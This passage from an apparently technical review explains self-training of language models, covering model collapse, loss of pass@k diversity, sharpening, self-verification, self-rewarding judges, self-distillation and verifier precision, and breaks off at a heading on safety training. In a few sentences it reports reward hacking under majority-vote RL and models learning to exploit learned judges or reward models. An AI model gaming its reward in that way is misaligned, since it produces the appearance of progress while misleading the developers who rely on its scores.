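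Suppose a model uses an approach in 1% of its outputs and is trained on a sample of 100 of them. The approach may be missing from the sample, or it may make up 1%, 2% or 3% of it, but its average share is still 1%. If the model exactly reproduces the proportions in each training sample, it can never recover an approach whose share has reached zero. After enough rounds, it gives only one answer. The chance that a particular answer is the one left equals its original probability, whether or not it is correct.

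The speed of the loss depends on the sample size. Let $D_t$ be the chance that two random outputs differ after $t$ rounds. Two outputs from the next model copy the same training sample with probability $1/M$, where $M$ is the number of samples, so on average

$$D_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right) D_t$$

Diversity halves in about 69 rounds with 100 samples, but in only two or three rounds with four samples. Real models lose diversity more slowly than this because they apply what they learn on one prompt to others and never assign a probability of exactly zero.

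### Model collapse and the reply

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes *model collapse*, the damage that builds up when each model trains on the previous one's outputs. The researchers first reported it in a 2023 preprint. In early collapse, the model loses the rare parts of the original distribution. In late collapse, its outputs vary little and hardly resemble the original data. The researchers attribute collapse to finite samples, models that cannot represent the data exactly, and training that does not find the best fit.

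Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and a collection of Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned the model on the real text, then gave it each block of 64 tokens and had it write the next 64. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, and they trained the next model on it without filtering.

Fine-tuning on the real text reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, from 115 to 34. Later generations trained only on generated text lost performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This could mean that perplexity rose from 20 to 28 or that it rose by 20 to 28 points, but either way the models remained much better than before fine-tuning. The loss was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. The damage is clearer in the samples, where the ninth generation responded to a passage about church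 architecture by listing jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

The experiment's design probably exaggerated the loss of rare text. The models generated text by beam search, which looks for likely continuations instead of sampling at random, so they would miss rare text however much they generated.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object to another assumption, that generated data replace the real data. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, and each round either replaced the dataset with the model's own stories or added those stories to it. With replacement, the test loss of a 9-million-parameter model rose from 1.82 to 2.39 by the fourth model and 2.91 by the tenth. With accumulation, the fourth model's loss was 1.74. Extra data explains only part of the difference, because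 training on a purely generated dataset as large as the accumulated one gave a loss of 2.18. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.3, which makes rare text rarer, raised the tenth model's loss under replacement to 9.85.

For linear regression, the test error after $n$ rounds has an exact formula. It is a constant, which depends on the noise and the amount of data per round, multiplied by one of these factors:

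| Training data in round $n$ | Factor | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Latest generated data only | $n$ | 10 |
| Latest generated data only, $n$ times as much | $\sum_{i=1}^n 1/i$ | 2.9 |
| Original data and all generated data | $\sum_{i=1}^n 1/i^2$ | 1.5 |

The last factor never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. Data from round $i$ make up a fraction $1/i$ of the training set when they enter it, so the effect of their noise on the squared error is multiplied by $1/i^2$.

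Accumulating data did not always stop the decline. Image models trained on faces still got slowly worse and largely stopped producing details such as glasses. The original data also does not have to come from humans. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, the language models' original data, so a fixed source of data from outside the loop protected those models.

### What carries over to filtered self-training

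*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that later analyses tie the severity of collapse to strong assumptions. The finite-sample argument still applies to filtered self-training, where a pipeline may draw only 4 to 64 samples per problem and discard many of them. But most pipelines reuse a fixed set of prompts, so the questions stay the same even though the model can lose ways of answering them. Self-Instruct is an exception because the model also writes the tasks. Most pipelines also stop after a few rounds, long before they would reach the limits described in the theory.

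The assumption that there is no filter fails here. A filter adds information from outside the model, and *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) works out the consequences for linear regression. In its analysis, a verifier accepts data close enough to its own estimate of the right answer. Training on the accepted data reduces random error but pulls the model towards the verifier's estimate. Over many rounds the model converges to that estimate, and the verifier's strictness affects only the speed. A biased verifier can therefore produce early gains that later stall or reverse. In an experiment with handwritten digits, an image model that started with 500 real examples produced sharp digits after 40 filtered rounds, but degraded severely without the filter.

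The benefit of accumulating data carries over only partly. Keeping human solutions or accepted outputs from earlier rounds preserves the approaches they contain, but not approaches that never appeared in any sample. STaR and ReST-EM build a new dataset each round and restart fine-tuning from the pretrained model, which serves as their fixed source outside the loop.

Under the definition of model collapse, any departure from the original distribution is also damage. Self-training is meant to change that distribution, partly by removing rare wrong answers. It does harm when it removes rare correct answers too, a loss that pass@k can detect.

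### When pass@1 rises and pass@k does not

Pass@k credits a problem if any of $k$ attempts solves it, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If the model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ per attempt, then over $N$ problems

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[1 - (1-p_i)^k\big]$$

A model that solves every problem 30% of the time has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@32 of almost 100%. If training makes it solve 45% of the problems every time and the rest never, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@32 falls to 45%. Later rounds then have no correct solutions to the other 55% to train on, because the filter can only select from what the model produces.

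In *B-STaR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found a mild version of this on MATH with Mistral-7B. Online RFT in the table is RFT with new samples drawn every 500 training steps, for nine rounds. The last column gives the share of problems with at least four different correct solutions among 32 samples. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Four or more correct |
|---|---|---|---|
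| SFT on the original solutions | 17.0 | 60.8 | 31.2 |
| ReST-EM | 22.8 | 60.0 | 33.6 |
| Online RFT | 23.0 | 57.2 | 38.2 |
| Online RFT with process reward model | 23.2 | 62.6 | 39.2 |
| B-STaR | 27.8 | 67.2 | 42.2 |

Online RFT scored 6 points higher than SFT on pass@1 but 3.6 points lower on pass@32. Yet it found several correct solutions for more problems, so the pass@32 loss came from problems that the model could solve only occasionally. Adding a process reward model removed the loss. The researchers suggest that filtering only by the final answer favours similar reasoning paths.

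Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, trained Mistral-7B for several rounds using SFT, DPO or the two in alternation. They then collected the test problems that a later model solved with greedy decoding and the first-round model did not. Given up to 64 attempts, the first-round model solved nearly all of them, so the later rounds had mostly raised the probability of solutions it could already produce. This evidence is weak for CommonsenseQA, where 64 guesses among five options would almost always include the right one, but more convincing for mathematics and code. Three measures of variety, based on wording, meaning and equations, fell over the rounds for both correct and incorrect answers. Models trained on GSM8K with repeated SFT also got worse at algebra problems from MATH.

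Pass@k does not always fall. Singh and colleagues report that it rose in their ReST-EM experiments with PaLM 2-L, though the gain was usually largest at $k = 1$. Accuracy under majority voting over 64 samples, which also depends on variety, improved from 44.0% to 48.8%.

### Why training on successes sharpens a model

Concentrating probability on outputs that were already likely is called *sharpening*. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, analyse how it arises in RL. In their theory, a base model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ generates a batch of outputs and a verifier marks the correct ones. Training then maximises reward with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for leaving the base model, which gives

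$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$$

The estimated reward $\hat r(y)$ is 1 for correct outputs in the batch and 0 for all others, including correct outputs that the model did not generate. As $\beta$ approaches zero, only the correct outputs in the batch keep any probability, much as in filtered fine-tuning.

The paper identifies two biases. Under *reinforcement bias*, each correct output gains probability in proportion to the probability it already had, provided the batch contains every correct output. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, with probabilities 0.30 and 0.01. Removing all the wrong answers raises these to 0.97 and 0.03. The common solution gains about 30 times as much as the rare one, but the ratio between them stays at 30 to 1.

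The ratio changes because of *selection bias*, the greater chance that a common solution appears in the batch at all. With 32 samples, the common solution almost certainly appears, while the rare one is missing 72% of the time. Training then leaves out the missing solution, just as it leaves out wrong answers. This bias is a form of sampling loss, because with unlimited samples, a perfect correctness filter and an exact fit would leave the mix of correct solutions unchanged. A real model, however, also generalises and favours approaches that succeed more often.

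In one of the paper's experiments, the GRPO-trained model beat the base model by 9.5 points at pass@1 and 10.3 points at pass@128. It fell behind only when $k$ was in the thousands, by 3.8 points at pass@8192.

The proposed remedy, differential smoothing, changes GRPO's weight $A$ for each output according to its log-probability:

$$A' = \begin{cases} A - \gamma_p \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } y \text{ is correct}\\ A + \gamma_n \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } y \text{ is wrong}\end{cases}$$

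Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the batch. With $\gamma_p = 0.03$, a correct solution that is 100 times less likely than another gets 0.14 more weight. The correction for wrong answers has the opposite sign because variety among them has no value. Across several models and mathematics benchmarks, the method raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 points over GRPO and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points. Filtered fine-tuning could use the first line by giving unlikely accepted outputs more weight, but the experiments cover only RL.

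Encouraging variety among all outputs, right or wrong, is less reliable. It raised pass@8 by 3.4% on number puzzles with about 16 different solutions each, but lowered it by 9% on logic puzzles with one or two solutions.

### Keeping what the model already has

ReST-EM keeps at most ten accepted solutions per problem. This cap balances easy and hard problems, but it can reduce variety within a problem if the ten are chosen at random. If an approach accounts for 5% of a problem's correct solutions, 29 correct samples include it 77% of the time, but ten chosen at random include it only 40% of the time. Removing duplicates first, roughly as RFT does, avoids much of this loss.

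Restarting from the base model undoes the changes to the weights, so approaches missing from the latest data start each round at their original probability. But the data still come from the previous round's narrower model. In the MATH comparison, ReST-EM restarted each round and online RFT did not. Their pass@1 was almost equal, but ReST-EM's pass@32 was 2.8 points higher. The two also differed in how often they drew new samples, so restarting may not explain the whole gap. Zeng and colleagues argue that restarting does not scale to large datasets.

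Mixing original data into each round limits how rare an output can become. If a share $s$ of the training data is generated and the rest comes from a fixed reference distribution, a perfectly fitted model gives every output at least $1-s$ times its reference probability. With equal parts of each, an approach that makes up 1% of the reference data stays at 0.5% or more. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the expected reward in such a loop still ends up above its starting level, while the distance from the reference stays bounded. However, the model also keeps relearning any poor examples in the reference data.

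Using more than one filter can preserve variety without original data. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, analyse a loop that picks one of two reward functions at random for each selection, using the first with probability $q$. If different outputs score highest on each, the model can keep both groups, and the first group's final share $a$ satisfies

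$$\frac{q - \kappa_1}{1 - \kappa_1} \;\le\; a \;\le\; \frac{q}{1 - \kappa_2}$$

where $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how much each reward function also favours the other's group. With $q = 0.5$ and both at 0.1, the share settles between 44% and 56%. The result assumes that the model fits each round perfectly and that outputs outside the two groups steadily lose probability.

### Adjusting the sampler: B-STaR

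B-STaR changes the sampling temperature and the filter's threshold as training proceeds. For each problem $i$, let $a_i$ be the number of accepted responses, $c_i$ the number of different correct ones among them, and $m$ the number of correct ones wanted. The *balance score* is

$$b_i = \frac{c_i}{a_i}\;\min\big(1,\; c_i/m\big)$$

The first factor rewards accepting few wrong responses, and the second rewards having enough correct ones. With $m = 8$, accepting two responses, both correct, scores 0.25, as does accepting 64 responses of which 16 are correct. Accepting ten responses of which eight are correct scores 0.8.

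Each round, the method tries different settings on a small set of training problems (600 for MATH) and uses those with the highest average score. In the mathematics run, the temperature rose from 0.5 to 1.1 by the fifth round. Early on, the model needed a low temperature to find correct answers at all, and later it needed more varied samples. The threshold, applied to the sum of answer correctness and a process reward score, fell from 0 to −0.1.

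On MATH, B-STaR's pass@1 and pass@32 were both 4.6 points higher than those of online RFT with the same reward model. Adjusting only the temperature raised pass@1 by 1.8 points, and adjusting only the threshold raised it by 1.4. On GSM8K, temperature alone accounted for 6.3 of the 7 points gained. The advantage was smaller with the stronger Llama 3.1-8B, where B-STaR reached 29.2% on MATH and ReST-EM reached 28.2%.

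### Sampling different strategies

Raising the temperature changes the wording of an answer more easily than the plan behind it. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, have the model plan several approaches before it writes any solution. They compare two methods. Verbalized Sampling, an existing method they adapt, has the model list approaches with estimated probabilities. Their own method, GROOT, has it draw a tree of the decisions a solution requires and pick paths that diverge.

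Either way, the model then receives each approach as a hidden instruction and writes a solution as if it had thought of the approach itself. The researchers discard responses that mention the instruction and remove the instruction from the training examples. The data are therefore off-policy in the same way as STaR's hinted rationales, except that the hint is a plan from the model instead of the correct answer.

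The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competitive programming problems that it had solved in at most two of 64 attempts. With four samples per problem, ordinary sampling solved 42 of 1,833 training problems and GROOT solved 155. After fine-tuning, the models were tested on equally hard problems from the same source (Cobalt) and on two other benchmarks, whose results are averaged in the table.

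| Training data | Cobalt pass@1 | Cobalt pass@64 | Other pass@1 | Other pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.5 | 21.9 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary, 4 samples | 0.7 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary, 64 samples, temperature 1.5 | 1.5 | 23.0 | 0.3 | 7.9 |
| GROOT, 4 samples | 3.5 | 30.5 | 1.4 | 15.5 |
| GROOT, 4 samples, wrong answers only | 3.1 | 26.4 | 1.1 | 12.8 |
| Verbalized, 4 samples | 4.1 | 30.2 | 1.8 | 17.5 |
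| Verbalized, 4 samples, wrong answers only | 3.3 | 29.1 | 1.1 | 14.8 |

Ordinary self-training raised pass@1 slightly but lowered pass@64 on Cobalt. Both planning methods raised both measures, even when the researchers kept only wrong solutions. They conclude that diversity can matter more than correctness, but this may depend on the choice of problems. The model's usual approach nearly always fails on these problems, so any training that moves it towards other approaches is likely to help. The solutions may also teach the model to commit to a plan before writing code, a benefit separate from diversity.

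Planning also beat ordinary sampling from a much larger teacher. With a longer output limit, training on solutions from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model gave a pass@64 of 13.4% on the two other benchmarks, while training on the small model's own solutions gave 20.1% with GROOT and 22.8% with Verbalized Sampling. The sample counts leave out the extra planning call for each problem, but these calls add little compared with the 16-fold larger budget that ordinary sampling had in the table.

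The advantage partly survived further training with RL. After RL, pass@64 on those benchmarks was 18.0% for the model that started from GROOT data, 16.0% for Verbalized Sampling and 10.9% for ordinary self-training. RL from the original model, without self-training, reached 11.4%. With a second model, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, all the starting points led to similar performance after RL, but the models trained on planned solutions reached it faster.

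## Can a model be its own filter?

An answer key, a program test or a reward model trained on human judgements brings information into self-training from outside the model. Many tasks have none of these, so several methods have the model judge its own outputs and then train it on the ones it rates highest. It is not obvious why this should work, since judging its own outputs gives the model no new information about the world.

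The usual explanation is that a model may not use everything it has learned when it generates text. Solving a sudoku takes search, for example, but checking a completed grid only requires looking at each row, column and box. If a model recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them, it can filter its own samples, and fine-tuning on the samples it keeps then trains it to produce such answers on the first attempt. The model learns no new facts, but it needs less computation to produce answers it could already find.

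### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model's own checking could help. Let $J(f)$ be the average score of a generator $f$, and let $w_g(x,y)$ be the weight that a verifier $g$ gives to output $y$. Reweighting the generator's outputs gives

$$f_g(y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\, w_g(x,y)$$

and the *generation-verification gap* is the resulting change in score:

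$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

In self-filtering, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. If the verifier either accepts or rejects each answer, the gap on one problem is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time and, as verifier, accepts 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers it accepts 32 right and 30 wrong, so accuracy rises to 52% and the gap is 12 points. If it accepted 50% of both, the gap would be zero. In general, the gap on a problem equals the covariance between weight and score, divided by the average weight. Rejecting more answers therefore doesn't raise accuracy unless the verifier favours right answers over wrong ones.

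The main formal claim is that one round of training improves the model by at least the gap, minus an error term for how far the new model falls short of the reweighted distribution:

$$J(f_{t+1}) - J(f_t) \;\ge\; \text{gap}(f_t, f_t) - \varepsilon$$

Song and colleagues estimated the gap for base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, sampling 128 answers per problem and checking each answer once. On mathematics, almost none of the checking methods gave the smallest models a positive gap, even though these models solved some of the problems. Among larger models, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew with pretraining compute, provided the models reasoned before scoring an answer.

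The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions, Qwen-2 72B answered 41% correctly but had a gap of less than one point, since recognising a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. On four-by-four sudoku, the same model solved 9% of puzzles and had a gap of 17 points. The 7-billion-parameter version had no gap on sudoku, so checking answers can be too hard for some models even when it is easy in principle.

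Further rounds soon stopped helping. The gap on grade-school mathematics fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Pass@k rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones. Two of the models improved by more than the gap in the first round, because fine-tuning taught them the required answer format. That gain would have looked like better reasoning if Song and colleagues had not measured the gap separately.

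### Sharpening towards the model's own preference

Gai and colleagues treat sharpening as a side effect of RL that reduces variety. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) uses the same word for the goal of self-training. In this account, a model has a *self-reward*, a score it can compute for any response without outside help, and sharpening moves probability towards the responses with the highest self-reward. Developers could also get these responses by sampling many times and choosing the best, but they would have to repeat the sampling for every query. Training does the extra computation once and stores the result in the weights.

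Their theory uses the simplest self-reward, the probability the model gives to the whole response. Scoring a response this way is easy, but finding the most probable response is hard. Suppose a model begins a response with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. After A it chooses evenly among ten endings, and after B it gives one ending 90% of the time. Greedy decoding starts with A and reaches a response with probability 0.06, whereas the most probable response starts with B and has probability 0.36.

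The difficulty of sharpening depends on how often the model already produces its most probable response $y^*(x)$. The *coverage coefficient* measures this:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

If that response has probability 0.02 on every prompt, the coefficient is 50. Fifty samples would miss the response 36% of the time, and 200 would miss it 2% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that SFT on the best of $N$ samples gives the most probable response a probability of at least $1-\delta$ on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts. The method needs about $C_{\text{cov}}/\epsilon$ samples per prompt, up to a logarithmic factor, and a number of prompts proportional to $1/(\delta\epsilon)$. They also prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples from the base model and reads its probabilities needs nearly as many samples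 in total. In practice, a probability above one half is enough, because greedy decoding will then find the response.

These theorems concern the response to which the model assigns the highest probability. That response may be wrong, and only experiments can show whether more probable responses are more often correct. Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses per prompt and kept the most probable one. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task, but it did not always beat greedy decoding. In some cases it favoured short answers that skipped the reasoning, because a shorter text has fewer probabilities to multiply. Fine-tuning Phi3.5-Mini on the selected responses raised its accuracy relative to greedy decoding by about 19% on MATH, but by only 2% on GSM8K. The researchers fine-tuned only for combinations where selection had looked promising, and reported the best checkpoint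 of each run.

### Majority votes

Another self-reward is agreement. The model answers a question many times, and each response is scored by how many others reach the same final answer. In Huang and colleagues' tests, choosing by majority generally improved accuracy more than choosing by probability.

Training on the majority answer works when the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt is. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and two wrong answers 30% each, the most common answer is right, and training on it can raise accuracy towards 100%. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and a single wrong answer 40%, the same training drives accuracy towards zero. Accuracy across a dataset can therefore rise at first even as the model becomes unable to solve some problems.

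A model can also agree with itself perfectly without being accurate, for example by answering "1" to every question. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2025 in which RL with majority votes or low uncertainty as the reward showed early promise, then led to reward hacking and collapse when training continued. Stopping early avoids the worst of this, but choosing when to stop requires some measure of accuracy other than the vote.

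### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Open-ended requests have no final answer to vote on. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had the model grade its responses instead. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading. They then repeated four steps:

1. A fixed chat model writes new prompts, using the method from Self-Instruct.
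2. The current model writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each response out of 5, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the researchers average the grades.
4. The highest- and lowest-graded responses form a pair, and the model trains on the pairs with DPO.

This departs from plain SFT because DPO learns from the rejected response as well as the preferred one.

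After the initial fine-tuning, the model won 9.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The next two models, each trained on pairs graded by the previous one, won 15.4% and 20.4%. In direct comparisons, the second model beat the first 55.5% to 11.7%, and the third beat the second 47.7% to 12.5%; the rest were ties. The models also became better at grading, so the third model learned from a better judge than the second had. They did not improve at mathematics and logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues infer that the training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), which has the model judge individual steps, also describes earlier self-rewarding methods as weak in mathematics.

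The model generated the grading examples, but the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings, and they used Claude 2 to decide when to stop each training run. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect outside judgement.

A model's grades are also biased. When Song and colleagues had models score their own answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often. Inflating all scores equally would not change which of four responses ranks highest, although it would produce more ties. A preference for a particular style is more serious because each round of training strengthens it. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for evaluating LLM judges, reports that they can favour models similar to themselves. Song and colleagues also warn that changes in output length during fine-tuning can make improvements look larger than they are. GPT-4 judged the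 comparisons here, so if both it and the model preferred longer answers, the win rate could rise without any improvement in content.

### Training on raw samples

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported large gains from simple self-distillation, a method with no judge. It samples one solution from a model for each of about 10,000 programming problems, then fine-tunes the same model on those solutions. The researchers removed only empty responses and single-line stubs, and never ran the code.

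On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent competitive programming problems, Qwen3-30B-Instruct improved from 42.4% to 55.3%. Its pass@5 rose more, from 53.5% to 71.6%, so the model had not simply settled on one approach. All six models tested improved, by 2.1 to 12.9 points.

This seems to contradict the earlier result that a model learns nothing, on average, from its own unfiltered samples. That result assumes that the samples come from the model's own distribution, and here they do not. The researchers changed two sampling settings. Temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$, and truncation then drops unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches $p$. If $S$ is the set of tokens that survive at some point in the text, training aims at

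$$q(v) = \frac{p_0(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_{u \in S} p_0(u)^{1/T}} \quad \text{for } v \in S, \qquad q(v) = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

where $p_0$ is the original model's distribution at that point.

The effect depends on the position in the program. Zhang and colleagues call a position a *lock* if only one token is right, and a *fork* if several continuations could lead to working solutions. Suppose a lock has one good token at 96%, a fork has three at 40%, 32% and 24%, and each also has four stray tokens at 1%. With the settings used for Qwen3-30B-Instruct (temperature 1.6, top-k 20 and top-p 0.8), the target for the lock's good token becomes 100%, and the targets for the fork's three good tokens become 38.5%, 33.5% and 28%. Both positions lose their stray tokens, and the choice at the fork becomes slightly more even.

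The training loss at each point splits exactly into two parts:

$$L = -\log \sum_{v \in S} p_\theta(v) \;+\; \text{CE}\big(q,\; p_\theta(\cdot \mid S)\big)$$

The first part moves probability onto the surviving tokens. The second part is the cross-entropy (CE), which is lowest when the model's relative probabilities for those tokens match the target. Truncation therefore filters tokens by the model's own probabilities, regardless of whether the finished program works.

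Truncating when the model is in use worked much less well than training it on truncated samples. The original Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored between 41.3% and 43.5% across the temperatures the researchers tried. They argue that any single decoding rule is a compromise, because a temperature high enough for the model to explore at forks also brings back stray tokens at locks. After training, the stray tokens are rarer to begin with, so a higher temperature does less damage.

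This explanation fits the main experiment better than it fits a more extreme one. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 2.0 without truncation, and about 62% of the outputs contained no usable code. Training on these outputs still raised the score to 48.1%. The theory predicts that, without truncation, a perfectly fitted model would behave like the original at a higher temperature, so training should be unnecessary. Imperfect fitting may explain some of the gain, but the experiment does not show how.

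The method also made some models worse at tasks other than competitive programming. The 30-billion-parameter models changed little on other benchmarks, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on the 2024 AIME and from 47.5% to 31.7% on writing shell commands. Llama 3.1-8B often answered AIME questions with a block of code instead of a number.

### Checking every sample strictly

A month later, Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, reached a less favourable conclusion about raw samples. In their method, the model writes eight solutions to each question and puts each one through three checks:

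- **Cycle consistency.** The model sees only the solution and guesses what the question was. It then compares its guess with the real question.
- **Factual errors.** It looks for false claims, miscalculations and faulty logic.
- **Total correctness.** It compares the solution with its own reasoning and rejects anything incomplete.

The model runs each of the three checks five times, and a solution must pass all fifteen runs. If a wrong solution had an independent 80% chance of passing each run, it would pass all of them only 3.5% of the time. A right solution with a 98% chance each time would pass all of them 74% of the time. Real checks are less effective than this, because a model that misses an error once will probably miss it again.

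The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3-4B on tests that played no part in choosing the checkpoint.

| Subject | Test | Original | Unfiltered training | Strict self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2026 | 59.3 | 62.3 | 69.3 |
| Mathematics | HMMT 2025 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 46.0 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 50.8 | 56.1 | 60.4 |
| Science | Humanity's Last Exam | 8.5 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
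| Code | LiveCodeBench v5 | 45.1 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Code | LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.5 | 36.4 | 41.9 |

Unfiltered training hurt only in code, and there by one or two points. In mathematics and science it helped, though less than training on checked solutions. The average gain in mathematics from strict checking was 8.4 points. (The abstract's figure of 16.7 adds the two tests together.)

The kind of check also mattered. Simply asking whether each solution was correct, also five times, gave an average gain of 4.9 points in mathematics. Song and colleagues had found that different checks make partly different mistakes. For Qwen-2 72B on mathematics, their best single check gave a gap of 2.51 points, and requiring a solution to pass three kinds of check raised it to 3.65.

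More checking did not always help. In coding, one solution per question with three repetitions of each check did about as well as eight solutions with five repetitions. Four solutions with a single repetition left the model slightly worse than the original. Some of this variation is probably noise, because each subject had only one or two tests.

The results support the idea that training can store the benefit of sampling and checking in the weights. Lee and Liang also applied the procedure at test time, which can require 168 model calls per problem. The trained models used one call and did better in five of six comparisons, across three model sizes and two mathematics tests.

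### What would reconcile the two results

The disagreement is only partial, since unfiltered training helped in two of Lee and Liang's three subjects. For code, the most obvious difference between the studies is the sampling settings. Lee and Liang used a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95. In the example above, these settings also remove the stray tokens, but they change the fork's probabilities to 44%, 33% and 23%. Their training therefore favours the leading option, while Zhang and colleagues' settings spread probability across the alternatives.

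However, sampling cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1-8B still gained 3.5 points when Zhang and colleagues sampled from it at a temperature of 0.8. Lee and Liang also trained Qwen3-4B on different problems and with a learning rate four times as high as Zhang and colleagues used, and the two groups tested their trained models with different settings. Neither group varied both the sampling settings and the filter on the same model and problems, which would be the clearest way to separate their effects.

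Truncation removes tokens to which the model assigns low probability at a given point, but it cannot remove a confident mistake in the plan of a solution. A check on the whole solution might catch such a mistake, so combining altered sampling with strict checking could do better than either alone, though neither paper tests the combination.

### Precision and the number of samples

A self-check inevitably lets some wrong answers through. To measure how much these harm training, researchers need a filter whose errors they can control. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, used program tests as the filter. *Precision*, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, mattered most in their experiments.

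The main task was to write a complete video game project from a short description. The strict filter launched each project in the game engine and accepted it only if the engine reported no errors. A looser filter checked only that the engine could open the project and quit. The looser filter accepted 887 of the 888 projects that the initial model wrote for the training tasks, but only 73 of those passed the strict filter.

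On 25 tasks from game types absent from training, the initial 14-billion-parameter model wrote projects that launched cleanly 8.8% of the time. Three rounds of training with the strict filter raised this to 13.6%, then 30.9%, then 42.2%. One round with the same number of projects from the looser filter gave 8.6%, no improvement on the initial model. Training on only eight strictly filtered projects, rather than the usual 67, still gave 11.3%.

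A game can launch without errors and still be bad. According to a separate judge not used in training, the share of projects that both launched and followed the description rose from 5.0% to 14.4%. The researchers avoided using such a judge as the filter because models can learn to exploit it, as they can any learned reward. The benchmark's visual judge scored art 1.8 times as high when real images replaced plain coloured shapes, even if the images were chosen at random.

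The researchers then varied precision directly, using programming problems with hidden tests. Each training set for Qwen3-4B had 1,300 solutions to the same problems, but the share that passed all the tests differed between sets. The last column shows what the gain would be if it were exactly proportional to precision.

| Precision | Gain in pass@1 (points) | Proportional gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.39 |
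| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.46 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.69 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 |

Half-correct data gave about half the benefit. In a related comparison, training only on wrong programs with valid syntax left pass@1 unchanged and lowered pass@8 by about 3 points. The gains here evidently came from correctness, unlike in simple self-distillation, where they came from altered sampling.

Rejecting good solutions lowered accuracy much less than accepting bad ones. When a quarter of the training solutions were wrong, accuracy was 1.58 points lower than with clean data. When the filter instead removed three-quarters of the correct solutions to each problem, accuracy changed by only 0.03 points. The size of the training set and the number of solutions per problem stayed the same, so other correct solutions replaced the removed ones. A strict self-check can therefore reject many good answers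 without losing much accuracy, provided that enough remain for each problem.

This asymmetry is specific to filtered fine-tuning. GRPO penalizes a correct answer marked wrong instead of just dropping it from the data. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with GRPO, rejecting correct answers appeared to do more harm than accepting wrong ones, although the difference in final test accuracy was not statistically clear.

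Drawing more samples did not make up for a loose filter. With the strict filter, going from 8 to 32 samples per problem added 1.62 points. With a filter that accepted programs passing at least half the tests but not all of them, the same increase added 0.31 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. The strict filter with 8 samples beat the looser filter with 32 by 1.78 points and used a quarter of the computation for generation and testing.

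## Self-written answers in safety training

Zhou and colleagues could run every program and launch every game before training on it. Developers cannot test most safety-relevant behaviour this way, such as whether an assistant was right to refuse a request or to accept being shut down. They usually start from a written description of how the model should behave, which OpenAI calls a specification and Anthropic a constitution. The model reads the relevant part while it writes its training answers, and developers remove that part from the examples before fine-tuning. This is context distillation, with a safety document as the context. A judge model may also filter the answers, and the model may rewrite them. In the most detailed experiments so far, improving the answers mattered much more than filtering them.

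### Deliberative alignment

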